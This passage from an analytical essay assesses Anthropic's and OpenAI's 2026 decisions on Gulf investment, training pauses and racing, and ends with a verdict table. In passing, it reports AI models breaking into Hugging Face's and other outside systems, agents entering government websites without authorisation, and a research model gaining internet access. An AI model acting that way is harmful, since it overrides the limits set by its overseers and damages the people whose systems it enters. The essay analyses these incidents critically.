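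Critics can argue more strongly that investors gain influence. Amodei himself wrote that the hope of further money would make later requests harder to refuse, and that Anthropic should hold firm when they came. He has also argued that democracies must stay ahead in AI, and in his November essay he gave the need to stop authoritarian states from building AI first as a reason not to pause. Defenders can reply that a shareholder does not receive the technology. But a company that relies on an authoritarian state's money may hesitate to criticise that state, or to support export controls that would hurt it.

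Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 from a group that included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. If the fund supplied a twentieth of the money, Anthropic could probably have raised that amount elsewhere, though this is less clear if the fund's presence persuaded others to invest. Either way, Anthropic foresaw the pressure such investors could put on it and accepted it, like Sabine, who promised her investors the largest fleet of vans in the country. If a Gulf investor one day threatens to withhold money unless Anthropic does something it shouldn't, the company will have little right to say it had no choice.

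Having made the decision, Anthropic still has a duty to tell the public how much these investors hold, what rights they have, and what it would refuse to do for them. A refusal is easier to keep once it is public. The company deserves limited credit for the candour of the message, because the public read it only after it leaked.

### Slowing down while the race went on

In the second half of 2026 both companies slowed some of their work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause: the company's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software, and a forthcoming model called Astra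 seemed close to a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped development over safety, and noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level. So OpenAI acted on roughly the type of commitment that Anthropic had dropped six months earlier. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

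OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI, describes the company's current controls. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the company had disclosed cases of its AI agents entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI also held back a newer version of Astra that its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

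Anthropic had said in August that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

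These decisions are good evidence against the claim that an AI company cannot slow down at all. OpenAI's is the more striking because OpenAI was under more commercial pressure. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that OpenAI's revenue grew to $6.7 billion in the second quarter while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. Despite this pressure, OpenAI paused, and it also accepted continuing monitoring of its models, which it estimated would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

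OpenAI deserves less credit for stopping after its models had broken into other people's systems than if it had stopped beforehand, just as a driver who brakes after hitting a cyclist has only done what anyone should. Anthropic's delay was a precaution, although it too had disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside systems during tests.

Amodei writes in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He seems to mean a halt across the whole field, so a six-week delay at one company does not contradict him. But the two adjectives support different defences. If a pause would be undesirable, Anthropic would be right to continue even if pausing were easy, so the difficulty adds nothing to its defence. His promise that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI also makes sense only if the company could stop.

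### Why a short pause proves little about a long one

Even if a short pause would do a company little harm, a year-long pause might do a lot. Suppose a company is twelve weeks ahead of its nearest rival and loses customers only when the rival has the better model. A six-week pause would halve its lead but lose it no customers. A thirty-week pause would leave it eighteen weeks behind, and many customers would have left by then. Making the pause five times as long may therefore do the company a hundred times as much harm.

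The pauses of 2026 were also partial. Liu reports that Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon and thought the August pause would affect only later ones. Critics who want a slowdown make a similar point about Anthropic. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. But if it is roughly right, Anthropic slowed down very little, so we can learn little from the delay about what a company would lose in a real halt.

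Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed at about the same time. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. Anthropic may therefore have lost hardly any ground to OpenAI, in which case its pause does not show that it could have stayed competitive after slowing alone.

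Some of the pauses may also have involved little sacrifice. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would spend the time refining them, as it might have done anyway. Liu reports similar doubts about OpenAI, and says some people suggested that companies could use safety to explain a training run that had gone badly. There is no public evidence that either company did this, and a third commenter on LessWrong thought that somebody inside Anthropic would expose a fake delay. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company gave something up by pausing. Embedded evaluators could help, if they were free to say what the company would have done without the pause.

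Even the critics do not think a single company can achieve what they want. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants a pause now partly to show China that the United States is serious. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Lifland and Bessent disagree about whether to try for an agreement, but both assume that China's choices could ruin a slowdown of several years.

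So the disagreement is about pauses of a few months. The evidence from 2026 should at least shift the burden of explanation to the companies. A company that has paused for six weeks can no longer just say that it is in a race. It should say how long it could wait, what it expects to lose after that, and why.

A company should also look for ways to gain time that set it back less. Anthropic says that as an experiment it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the waits would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four. On his figures, a two-week wait for each model would do more than the six-week delay. If he is right, being unable to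 take a long pause would not explain why a company had not adopted a longer waiting period.

OpenAI's pauses left it with some duties of its own. It said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it resumed within two weeks. Three days before that, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company admitted that such documents could not yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. If it publishes the documents that justified resuming, outsiders will be able to judge whether eleven days was long enough. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman has also raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause with rival companies. He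 raised it at a staff meeting, and a public offer with a date and a length would be harder for rivals to ignore.

### Verdicts

The verdicts below are provisional, because each depends on a fact that people still dispute.

| Decision | Main plea | Verdict | Disputed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Justification: pausing alone would leave less careful developers in front | Withdrawing the promise openly was defensible. Letting people think it was binding was a fault. Anthropic has not shown that going ahead is safer. | How much Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals |
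| OpenAI's clause on careless rivals | Justification: a safeguard does less good once a rival has released a similar system without one | Acceptable only if OpenAI meets its own conditions and shows its evidence. It is not a plea of pressure. | Whether a second unsafe system adds much risk, and whether the clause survives the revision |
| Anthropic seeks Gulf investment | Justification, with admitted regret | No excuse, because no vital interest was at stake. Possibly justified if the investors gain no influence. | Whether the money was available elsewhere, and how much influence came with it |
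| OpenAI and Anthropic slow down only briefly | "We could not stop for longer" | False of a few weeks, unproven for a few months, and plausible for several years alone | What a pause of three to six months would cost |
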